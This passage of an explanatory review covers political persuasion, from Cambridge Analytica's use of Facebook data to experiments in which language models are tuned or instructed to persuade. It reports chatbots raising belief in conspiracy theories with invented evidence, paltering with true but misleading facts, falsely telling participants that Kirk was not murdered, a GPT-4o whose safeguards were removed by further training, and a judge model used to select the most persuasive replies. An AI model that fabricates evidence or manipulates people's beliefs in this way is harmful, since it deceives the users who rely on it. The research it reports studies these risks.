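These experiments came too late to guide Cambridge Analytica, which began buying Facebook data in 2014. Cambridge Analytica was the brand mostly used by the SCL group, a British firm that had also sold communication work to governments and armed forces. The fullest official account of its political work comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO announced an investigation in May 2017, after allegations about the targeting of political advertisements during the referendum on leaving the European Union. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) described its findings from 31 servers, 42 laptops and computers and more than 300,000 documents.

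Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had built an app called "thisisyourdigitallife" that included a personality quiz and asked for access to the user's Facebook data. About 300,000 people used it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about a user's friends, unless those friends had changed their privacy settings, so Kogan's app gathered data on up to 87 million people. Facebook restricted this kind of access in April 2014 but gave existing apps a grace period. Kogan asked to keep his access after the grace period for research, and Facebook refused. The app kept collecting data during the grace period, and in June his company, Global Science Research, signed a contract to sell SCL the data or predictions based on them.

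SCL eventually received data on about 30 million registered American voters. It used names, dates of birth and locations to match this data with voter files and consumer data it had bought elsewhere. A matched record might contain a person's address, voting history, likely party and predicted personality. SCL used these records to calculate further scores and look for groups of similar people whom campaigns could target with advertising.

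Campaigns bought both software and advertising. For the 2014 midterm elections, SCL commissioned AggregateIQ, a Canadian company, to build RIPON, a tool for organising canvassing by door, telephone and email. AggregateIQ also placed online advertisements for SCL's clients. In its marketing material, SCL promised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration.

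The ICO found that SCL's analysts mostly used well-known algorithms from free software libraries, and it saw no sign of proprietary methods. It judged that the predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models. SCL's own staff doubted the predictions and worried about the gap between the company's public claims and its actual work. The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of the data in the 2016 presidential election but couldn't determine whether any particular advertisement had relied on Kogan's data. It was investigating the handling of personal data, so it did not estimate how many votes the advertising changed.

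The ICO concluded that SCL had no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early work on UK Independence Party membership data, and that the data Kogan supplied to SCL covered American voters. The most persistent myth is still that Cambridge Analytica worked on the campaign. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), for example, states that the company was involved in Vote Leave. The confusion may come from AggregateIQ, which did work for Vote Leave but used the campaign's own data and Facebook's standard tools. Some Brexit supporters made the opposite mistake of treating the ICO's letter as a general acquittal. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that the letter was limited in scope and that the use of Facebook data without adequate consent remained a scandal. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, and Alexander Nix,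 who ran Cambridge Analytica, received a seven-year ban from serving as a company director.

### Tests with language models

Even with perfect personality data, an advertiser used to need a writer for every version of an ad. Language models have made writing these versions almost free. In the 2024 study mentioned above, Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 short prompts such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Across seven experiments with 1,788 people, 20 of the 33 effects they tested were statistically significant. Most of these were preferences between ads or ratings of how persuasive an ad seemed. When each participant saw only one version, matching the ad to their personality raised the ratings but had no significant effect on how much people said they would pay for the phone or donate to a politician. In the final experiment,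 people were willing to spend $117 more on a weekend in Rome after reading a personalised ad than after a generic one, but there was no reliable difference for Nike sneakers.

Simchon and colleagues found that British participants rated real political ads from Facebook as slightly more persuasive when the wording suited their level of openness. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads for people high or low in openness. The benefit of matching was less than half as large for ChatGPT's versions as for the real ads, and for GPT-3's it was too small to distinguish from chance. Using simulated ratings, the researchers estimated that matching could move an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000 above the middle of a five-point persuasiveness scale. They counted these people as persuaded and pointed out that small margins often decide elections, but rating an ad highly doesn't necessarily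 mean voting for the party that paid for it.

Studies that measured political attitudes have mostly found less benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write generic messages and messages tailored to people's personal attributes. Both kinds persuaded people, but the tailored messages were no more persuasive, however many attributes GPT-4 used. This may be because the best argument on an issue is much the same for everybody, or because GPT-4 was poor at inferring what people in narrow demographic groups believe. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found that messages from a language model generally shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but that tailored messages had no demonstrable advantage over a single generic one. In later experiments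 with chatbots, Hackenburg and other colleagues found that personalisation added less than one percentage point.

These results don't prove that tailoring is useless. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) acknowledged in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that their experiment covered only demographic tailoring with one model and one style of prompt. Conversation may also give a model more chances to use what it knows about someone. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, its odds of changing the opponent's mind were about 80% higher than a human debater's. Without that information, its lead was much smaller.

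*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) may help explain why the results conflict. Personalised donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of its two studies, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse in both. An experiment that compares matching with mismatching messages may therefore be measuring the harm done by a bad match as well as the benefit of a good one. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) still describes the evidence as mixed. The most reasonable reading is that tailoring to personality gives at best a small advantage over a strong generic message, and that people's ratings of advertisements exaggerate that advantage.

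### Warning people

If tailoring does give an advantage, telling people about it might remove it. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues tested this in three studies with 1,767 British and other participants recruited online (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025). Each person saw five political ads that did not match their personality and ten that did. Before five of the matching ads, a pop-up warned that the ad appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and was probably a result of microtargeting. In the first study, the average ratings on a five-point scale were 2.47 for non-matching ads, 2.68 for matching ads without a warning and 2.66 for matching ads with one. The warning had a statistically detectable effect in only one of the three studies, and that effect was too small to matter.

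In 2024, Matz and colleagues similarly found that the benefit of matching was no smaller among participants who were told that an AI had written the iPhone ads for particular personalities. The pop-up studies are a weaker test of disclosure than they appear, because the researchers told participants that the personality scores came from their own survey answers. People might react more strongly to learning that a stranger had inferred those scores from their browsing. Carrella and colleagues also suggest that some participants may have taken the warning as a recommendation, because it told them that the ad suited them.

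The model behind the proposed warnings could also help campaigns manipulate people. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* (Simchon, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) linked people's personalities to the kinds of text they prefer to read, as groundwork for a tool that would alert users to manipulation. The following year, Simchon and two of the same colleagues used the model to check that ads rewritten by ChatGPT would appeal to the intended personality type. A campaign could likewise use it to discard the versions that wouldn't.

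### Method, data and access

Cambridge Analytica could have got most of what the published method offered elsewhere. The ICO traced Kogan's approach to his own earlier work on Likes and personality, and did not attribute it to Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel in its letter. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Kosinski never worked for the company, and he said he had been warning about the risks for years. Readers of the 2013 paper could learn that Likes were worth collecting, which is a valuable hint, but the statistics needed to exploit them were already standard.

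Data were much scarcer than methods. A model that predicts personality has to learn from people who have both taken a test and shared their Likes, and a campaign then needs the Likes of the voters it wants to reach. SCL paid Kogan for these data, and into 2015 it was discussing a survey of its own to replace his. His app collected data on so many people because Facebook let apps access data about users' friends, not because of any discovery in psychology. Stricter rules at Facebook a few years earlier would have hindered SCL far more than withholding the 2013 paper from publication.

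The uplift from the 2017 experiments is different because anyone with an advertising account could copy them without holding any personal data. Matz and colleagues published the lists of Likes they used. Copying the method would still depend on Facebook offering those Likes as targeting options, which it can withdraw. The gain would also be modest, at around 50 extra sales per million people if the disputed results are right. Language models have since made tailored copy easy to produce, but they produce persuasive generic messages just as easily, so a campaign that already uses a language model has less reason to find out people's personalities.

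## Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, and for them

Matching a message to someone's personality adds little, but a chatbot can also respond to the particular reasons a person gives for a belief. Researchers first used chatbots this way to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, and some of them later reversed the instructions to test whether chatbots could also strengthen it. Because little changed except the direction of the argument, these experiments are the most direct test so far of whether a method of persuasion works equally well in both directions.

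### The original experiments

Many psychologists have thought that people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy needs, such as a sense of control or uniqueness, and that evidence therefore can't change their minds. In 2024 Costello and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that most corrections are too general. Two people who think 9/11 was an inside job may have different reasons. Someone suspicious about share trading before the attacks won't be persuaded by a leaflet about the melting point of steel.

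Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people whose rating was 50 or above. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo each person's reasons and rating and told it to persuade them to stop believing the theory. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. People in the control group discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats.

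In the results as first published, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in the other. In the experiment with the larger fall, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not measurably shrunk when the researchers questioned the same participants again after ten days and after two months. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their beliefs.

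A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from representative conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading, although the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo hadn't mentioned accuracy. About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The conversations did not significantly lower these participants' belief. This hints that the chatbot persuaded people because the facts supported its arguments, but the group was so small that the estimate is extremely uncertain.

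The researchers recognised that others could misuse the method, and warned that, without safeguards, such models might lead people into unfounded beliefs. They named as a key open question whether the method works equally well with true and false content. MIT Sloan's press release, *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), repeated the warning.

Later experiments extended the method to other beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Conversations tailored to people's information and conversations tailored to their values both reduced confidence in these claims, and their effects did not differ significantly. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that conversations with a chatbot durably reduced such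 beliefs and improved attitudes towards Jews. The ADL, an American organisation against antisemitism, supported the study.

### Why the conversations work

An AI might persuade people because it seems neutral, because it is patient and friendly, or because it writes so much. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 conspiracy believers. In the first, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. It worked about as well when the researchers presented it as a debate, when they told the model to inform people without trying to persuade them, and when they halved the length of its replies.

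Only one change clearly weakened the effect. When the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by 3.8 points. GPT-4 used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion instead. In about nine in ten of its opening messages to this group, it asked the participant to think about people affected by the event, such as the victims of 9/11.

This is almost the reverse of deep canvassing, where stories reduced prejudice and arguments alone had no detectable effect. Both findings may well be right, because the canvassers were trying to change feelings about a group of people, while the chatbot was meant to change a belief about what happened. The chatbot experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect, so friendliness or length might still make a smaller contribution.

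Some of these results would be useful to a dishonest persuader. When the researchers told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, belief still fell by 9.1 points, so disclosing the aim may protect people as little as the pop-up warnings about microtargeting did. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. Someone who already knew a person's reasons could therefore send one email or reply to one post instead of holding a conversation. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, a 2025 study found that the chatbot also worked when participants thought it was human, so the persuader may not need to be an AI.

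If chatbots persuade mainly by presenting evidence, they should be more persuasive when arguing for true claims, because there is usually more and better evidence for them. But a language model can make up evidence, and few people will check it in the middle of a conversation.

### Conspiracy theories about breaking news

Evidence is scarcest just after a shocking event, when new theories spread quickly. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran one experiment within two weeks of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and another about a week after the September 2025 murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. They used versions of Google's Gemini with 472 and 1,042 people who held conspiratorial views about the events. Belief fell by about 7 points more than in a control group, and by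 about 6 points more than among people who read a fact-checked list of what was known. These effects are around half the size of those reported in 2024 for older theories.

Almost nobody knew anything about the motives of the man who shot Trump. In conversations about that shooting, Gemini used fewer facts than chatbots use against older theories. It relied more on asking open questions, pointing out how much was still unknown and recommending reliable sources. There was more information about Kirk's killer, and Gemini used it. In 34 conversations, however, Gemini wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding them barely changed the immediate results, but they show that a chatbot used to argue against conspiracy theories can spread a falsehood without anyone intending it.

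The researchers also tested whether the conversations gave people lasting resistance to new conspiracy theories. After a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had discussed the first one with the debunking chatbot were less likely to expect a cover-up. The Kirk conversations had no significant effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan. A month later, they seemed to have reduced belief in other popular conspiracy theories by about 3 points, but this result was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for differences in who returned for the follow-up.

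Costello and colleagues tested only debunking, but they acknowledge that bad actors might use the same approach to promote emerging theories. Promotion might even be easier than debunking when news is breaking, because emphasising how much is unknown helps a conspiracy theorist at least as much as a sceptic, and fact-checkers have little to cite in the first few days.

### Reversing the instructions

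*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reported three experiments in January. The July version, retitled *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, added a fourth and revised some of the figures. Altogether 3,996 American adults took part.

Unlike the 2024 participants, these people were undecided. A language model checked that each person's description of a theory sounded uncertain, and the researchers kept only those who rated their confidence between 25 and 75. This made the comparison fair. Committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways, so if the chatbot had argued against theories with believers and for them with sceptics, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the argument from the effect of the audience.

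The researchers then randomly chose whether the chatbot would argue for or against the theory. The instructions were otherwise the same. In both cases, the researchers told the chatbot to build the most compelling case it could, to argue as a confident expert and not to retreat. They also explicitly allowed it to invent evidence, even when it was debunking. Participants typically sent four or five messages, and in the first three experiments the median conversation lasted between five and six minutes.

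In Study 1, which used the version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards, bunking raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1. The two effects were also similar in size in Study 2, which used the ordinary version. Bunking worked on several kinds of theory. In the January analysis of Study 1, it raised belief by about 14 points for theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy and by about 20 points for theories about COVID-19. It also made people slightly more inclined to believe conspiracy theories the chatbot hadn't mentioned.

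This could happen quickly, as in the chemtrails conversation, where one participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49% to 99%. GPT-4o endorsed the theory in its first reply, cited supposed classified documents, and said independent laboratories had found barium, aluminium and strontium in the air. The participant replied that it "looks like it affects more than behavior". GPT-4o then described damage to health and ecosystems, said nobody had consented to the spraying, and expressed sympathy with the participant's alarm. The participant ended by writing that "everyone needs to stand up and help with change".

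The researchers then disclosed that the AI might have used fabricated information. A new instance of GPT-4o, given the full transcript and the original instructions, corrected the false claims. The participant's confidence dropped to 10%, far below where it had started. Both the rise and the fall were extreme, but the average followed the same pattern. In the January analysis of Study 1, the correction lowered belief by 17.7 points, leaving people about 6 points less convinced than before the experiment.

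### Misleading people with accurate claims

In Study 3, the researchers stopped allowing ordinary GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Bunking then raised belief by only 4.55 points, while debunking still lowered it by about 11. The researchers call these results exploratory because they did not preregister Study 3 separately, but it repeated the registered design of Study 2 with new instructions. Since they removed the permission and added the rule at the same time, it isn't clear how much effect the rule had on its own.

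Some of the drop occurred because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in some of the bunking conversations, about 15% according to the January analysis. It often began these conversations by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it set out accurate facts. Belief fell by about 14 points in these conversations, and the published figures imply that it rose by about 8 points in the rest. So roughly half of the reduction came from weaker arguments for the theories, and the other half came from GPT-4o ending up arguing against them.

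A rise of 8 points is still substantial for a chatbot restricted to accurate claims. An automated fact-checker gave the bunking claims in Study 3 an average accuracy of 90 out of 100, almost the same as the debunking claims. Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to *paltering*, misleading people with statements that are each true. A chatbot could tell the chemtrails participant that American forces seeded clouds during the Vietnam War, that scientists have proposed spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, and that rainwater can contain aluminium. These statements are all true, but they aren't evidence that aircraft spray chemicals to control behaviour. The participant could easily think they were, especially if the chatbot didn't mention that aluminium is common in ordinary dust.

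Paltering was probably important even when GPT-4o was free to lie. Most of its bunking claims in the first two experiments were accurate. In the January analysis, bunking still raised belief by 13.4 points in Study 1 and 9.7 in Study 2 in the most accurate quarter of conversations. A system that checked claims one at a time would have flagged little in those conversations.

Some of the participants who were persuaded may not have been misled. One of the participants' theories was that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists have not ruled out. A fair account of the evidence could reasonably make an undecided person more confident in that theory, and the average effect combines such cases with those about chemtrails.

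The truth constraint is easy to add and surprisingly effective, but a propagandist who writes the instructions can leave it out. It protects people only if the company that provides the model builds it in. Doing so may make the model less persuasive, since in political conversations the methods that make models more persuasive have tended to make them less accurate.

### Newer models

Study 4 tested four newer models on 1,272 people, using the original instructions that allowed invented evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 promoted the theories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused, and the people it was supposed to persuade ended up believing the theory less.

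In *Just the Facts*, GPT-5.2 lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 14.6 points. So a company can make a chatbot that argues well against conspiracy theories but won't argue for them, even if the underlying method can raise belief as well as lower it.

This kind of asymmetry is less secure than one that comes from human psychology. If GPT-5.2 refuses a propagandist's request, he can use one of the other three models. He could also remove a model's safeguards with further training, as the research organisation FAR.AI did to produce the GPT-4o used in Study 1. The experiment was also an easy test of refusal, because the researchers openly instructed the models to argue a false case with invented evidence. Someone who asked for a list of suspicious facts about a subject, or for a speech by a fictional character, might get more help.

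### Whether the truth has an advantage

The best evidence against an advantage for truth is that bunking and debunking had nearly equal average effects in Studies 1 and 2. However, the debunking chatbot was also allowed to lie in those studies, and it sometimes did. In the January analysis of Study 1, 10% of its claims scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 20% of the bunking chatbot's claims. In real life, an honest debunker would usually face a propagandist who is willing to make things up. The closest comparison to that situation is between truthful debunking in Study 3, which had an effect of about 11 points, and unrestricted bunking in the first two studies, which had an effect of 12 to 14 points. The small gap means little because the studies involved different groups of people, but there is no sign that an honest debunker would be more persuasive.

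People in Studies 1 and 2 also rated the bunking chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because the bunking chatbot supported an idea the participants already found plausible, while the debunking chatbot had to challenge them. The preference was not consistent, though, and the pooled ratings from all four studies favour debunking.

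Debunking, however, was more likely to produce large changes in belief. In the January analysis of Study 1, belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the debunking group and 8% of the bunking group. Bunking more often produced small changes, as if it had persuaded people that the theory might have some merit. The researchers found this pattern after the fact, and part of it may come from the scale. The average participant started at about 55, so there was more room to fall than to rise. Anyone who started at 40 or above could fall by 40 points, but nobody who started above 60 could rise by that much.

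The successful corrections are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence of an advantage for truth than they seem. They show that people can give up a false belief they acquired a few minutes earlier. The researchers didn't also debunk a theory and then try to bunk it again, which they would have needed to do to find out whether truth is harder to dislodge. The correction also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers first admitted that the earlier chatbot might have deceived people, and propagandists rarely admit this.

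In Study 4, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking influenced what they were willing to post more than bunking did, possibly because people worry about looking foolish. This could matter a lot, since a false belief does less harm if its holder keeps quiet about it. But some of the gap may also be due to GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to bunk but was given the same weight as each of the other three models in the main comparison.

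The evidence that truth has a natural advantage is suggestive at best. The truth constraint and GPT-5.2's refusals gave truth a much clearer advantage, and both depend on choices by whoever builds or instructs the chatbot.

### Undecided participants and immediate corrections

All of the bunking results come from undecided people, who were presumably easier to persuade than someone who is sure the moon landings happened. The experiments don't show how often a chatbot could convert people who firmly reject a conspiracy theory. Undecided people are still a realistic target, since a propagandist has little reason to spend time on anyone else.

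The posts in Study 4 were hypothetical, and people may behave differently when their friends can see what they write. The participants had also agreed to talk to an AI for a paid survey. A propagandist would first have to get people to talk to a chatbot, as would a debunker.

Nobody knows how long the effects of bunking would have lasted, because the researchers corrected the false claims immediately. It would have been wrong to send people home believing invented claims about vaccines or elections. As a result, there is no bunking equivalent of the two-month follow-up in the 2024 study, and these experiments could not have detected whether false beliefs fade faster or more slowly than true ones.

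The correction was thorough by the standards of the field, and on average people finished the study less convinced than when they began. Some individuals may still have remained persuaded, and the final rating came immediately after the correction, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that debriefing rules written for a single fake article may not be adequate for a conversation that adapts to the person.

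Wardle and colleagues also think debunking can do harm. They read the transcripts of the 2024 experiments and found people who were furious with the chatbot. One called it "a pile of wires and electrical impulses" and told it to take a hike. Others dismissed it as naive for trusting official sources. Wardle and colleagues suggest the experience may have strengthened some of these people's beliefs or put them off AI. Their quotations show that people resisted, but not that the conversation left anyone more convinced of a conspiracy theory.

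### What the researchers released

The researchers have been unusually open. Anyone can browse the conversations from both the debunking and bunking experiments online, and the July version of the bunking paper includes the exact instructions for every group.

The instructions would barely help a propagandist. The 2024 debunking prompt was a single paragraph of plain English, and GPT-4 Turbo produced about 1.4 million words of conversation from it. Anyone could turn it into a bunking prompt by changing a few phrases. Letting the model invent evidence is also an obvious idea.

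The bunking conversations could be more useful, because someone could study the ones that worked or use them to train another model. But three of the four newer models in Study 4 would write new, similar conversations on request, about any theory a propagandist chose. The comparison between models may be more valuable information. A propagandist can learn from it to avoid GPT-5.2, and the other companies can learn that a rival has solved a problem they have not.

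Some of the researchers have also released tools, but only for debunking. In a Wall Street Journal interview that To Vima republished, David Rand, who worked on both the 2024 and 2026 experiments, described a public website and accounts on the social network Bluesky that check posts when users tag them. He said versions for X and Facebook would follow. Other readers also see the replies, so one correction can reach many people. A propagandist could build accounts that argue for conspiracy theories, but would have learned little from these tools about how.

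Publishing the conversations carries a different risk for the participants, who often revealed their politics or personal experiences. Costello and colleagues removed personal information from the 2024 transcripts, but Wardle and colleagues warn that a detailed story can identify someone even without a name. However, they could not have studied the angry participants if the transcripts had stayed private.

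## Training language models to persuade on political issues

The conspiracy researchers mostly used chatbots as the companies supplied them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made language models more persuasive to measure how dangerous they could become. *Science* published the study in December 2025. Half of its ten authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of AI. AISI acknowledged in a public summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, that there was little evidence of anyone using such systems for malicious persuasion on a large scale. It wanted measurements in case that changed, so that safeguards would not rest on speculation.

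### Ordinary models

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three experiments in the UK with 76,977 participants (42,357 individuals, some of whom took part more than once). Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, explained their view, and then exchanged messages with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group.

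Conversing with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved participants' opinions by between 8 and 9 points. Reading a 200-word message by the same model moved them by 6.1 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that conversation is much more persuasive. Their supplementary results suggest that this advantage is short-lived. When they questioned participants again a month later, the effect had shrunk to 3.2 points for the conversation and 3.0 for the message.

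Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than many people had feared. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The difference came from the later stages of training, in which a developer shapes how a model behaves.

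### Persuasion training

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. The first was to train them further on the most successful conversations from the first experiment, so that they would imitate what had worked. This added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The second method used another model as a judge. The researchers trained the judge on tens of thousands of earlier conversations, and on how far each participant's opinion had moved, to predict how persuasive a reply would be at a given point in a conversation. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted several replies, and the participant saw only the one the judge ranked highest. Selecting replies this way made the chatbot more persuasive without training it further.

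With the judge, open models (ones that anybody can download and modify) gained 2.32 points on top of an average effect of 7.3. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported in a preprint of the same title that the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from about 6 points to 9. This made the model at least as persuasive as the far larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were so alike that choosing among them made little difference.

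The method may be capable of larger gains than these, because the judge compared only replies that the chatbot had written under the same instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing among different styles of argument would work better. They also estimated the combined effect of the best model, instructions, training and personal information, using the 500 conversations that a statistical model had predicted would be most persuasive. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

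### Facts, stories and personal information

The chatbots followed one of eight sets of instructions, most of them based on an established theory of persuasion. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a basic request to be persuasive. Deep canvassing and moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic request.

This doesn't contradict the field experiments on deep canvassing, because those aimed to reduce prejudice, while most of these conversations were about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that such strategies may work less well when an AI uses them, for example because people see it as less empathic.

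The persuasiveness of each strategy was closely correlated with the number of checkable claims the chatbots made when using it. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion.

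However, the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims. A chatbot told to use evidence may also sound more expert or write more, and either could be what persuades people. The result also doesn't hold for every model. In later tests, instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT substantially less so.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), limited the flow of information more directly. It pitted AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI replied almost instantly with 294 words on average. Six months earlier, the political scientist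 Lisa Argyle had judged in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025) that AI was a very good persuader on the average political issue but probably not a superhuman one.

Most of the debaters then came back for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, which was only 1.6 more per conversation, and they were not reliably more persuasive. If each claim is worth 0.3 points, the expected gain was about half a point, too small for the experiment to detect.

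When the researchers held AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is good evidence that AI wins by writing more, and faster, than a person can. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of facts from that of other things a longer message can contain, such as explanation or reassurance. Length also can't matter equally at every level, since halving the replies of the chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories made little difference, while this experiment cut the AI's messages to about a sixth of their length.

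Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in some conditions also details such as age, education and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. Models without this information could still respond to whatever people wrote during the conversation, so the figure measures only the value of knowing more about someone in advance, which is the kind of knowledge Cambridge Analytica was selling.

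### More claims, more false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, and tested its ratings against those of two professional fact-checkers. The checker rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

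The judge used in persuasion training caused a smaller drop of 2.2 percentage points in the share of accurate claims. Training by imitation raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasiveness unchanged, so a model can become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. Among open models that had all received the same later training, the larger ones were more accurate and more persuasive.

The evidence suggests that the models did not persuade people by lying. When the researchers told one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more false claims weren't more persuasive either. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a senior author who also worked on the conspiracy experiments, told *Science News* (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).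 He suspects that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

The test with fabricated information was weak because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. It can't show what would happen if a model constantly made false claims. The comparison across conditions is better evidence that false claims were a by-product, but it shows only a correlation.

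If Rand is right, honest campaigners are the most at risk of spreading falsehoods by accident. Someone who asks a chatbot for as much evidence as possible, and passes it on in good faith, may spread more false claims than someone who asks for a moving story. Argyle pointed out that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so lying neither helps nor hinders a dishonest campaigner's efforts to persuade.

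A truth constraint would also probably hinder propagandists less on political issues than it did in the conspiracy experiments. There are few good, true arguments that aircraft spray chemicals to control behaviour, but there are plenty on both sides of debates about tax or immigration policy, and a persuader can leave out the inconvenient ones.

### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

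Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than votes. On the day that *Science* published the British study, *Nature* published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, in which Hause Lin, Rand and others reported experiments on three national elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then randomly assigned each of them a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. The chatbots had instructions to be respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge the person's own views. The models used in the research included GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025).

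The chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. According to Waldron, the larger effect was about four times that of traditional advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that roughly one person in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported a change in voting intention. About a third of the effect in the United States remained a month later.

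These experiments support the main findings from Britain. Chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts, and they were more persuasive when discussing a candidate's policies than the candidate's personality. Argyle noted that Lin and colleagues detected no benefit from personalisation. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-wing ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts. An instruction to be accurate is therefore only a partial safeguard, and it may fail more often for one side than the other.

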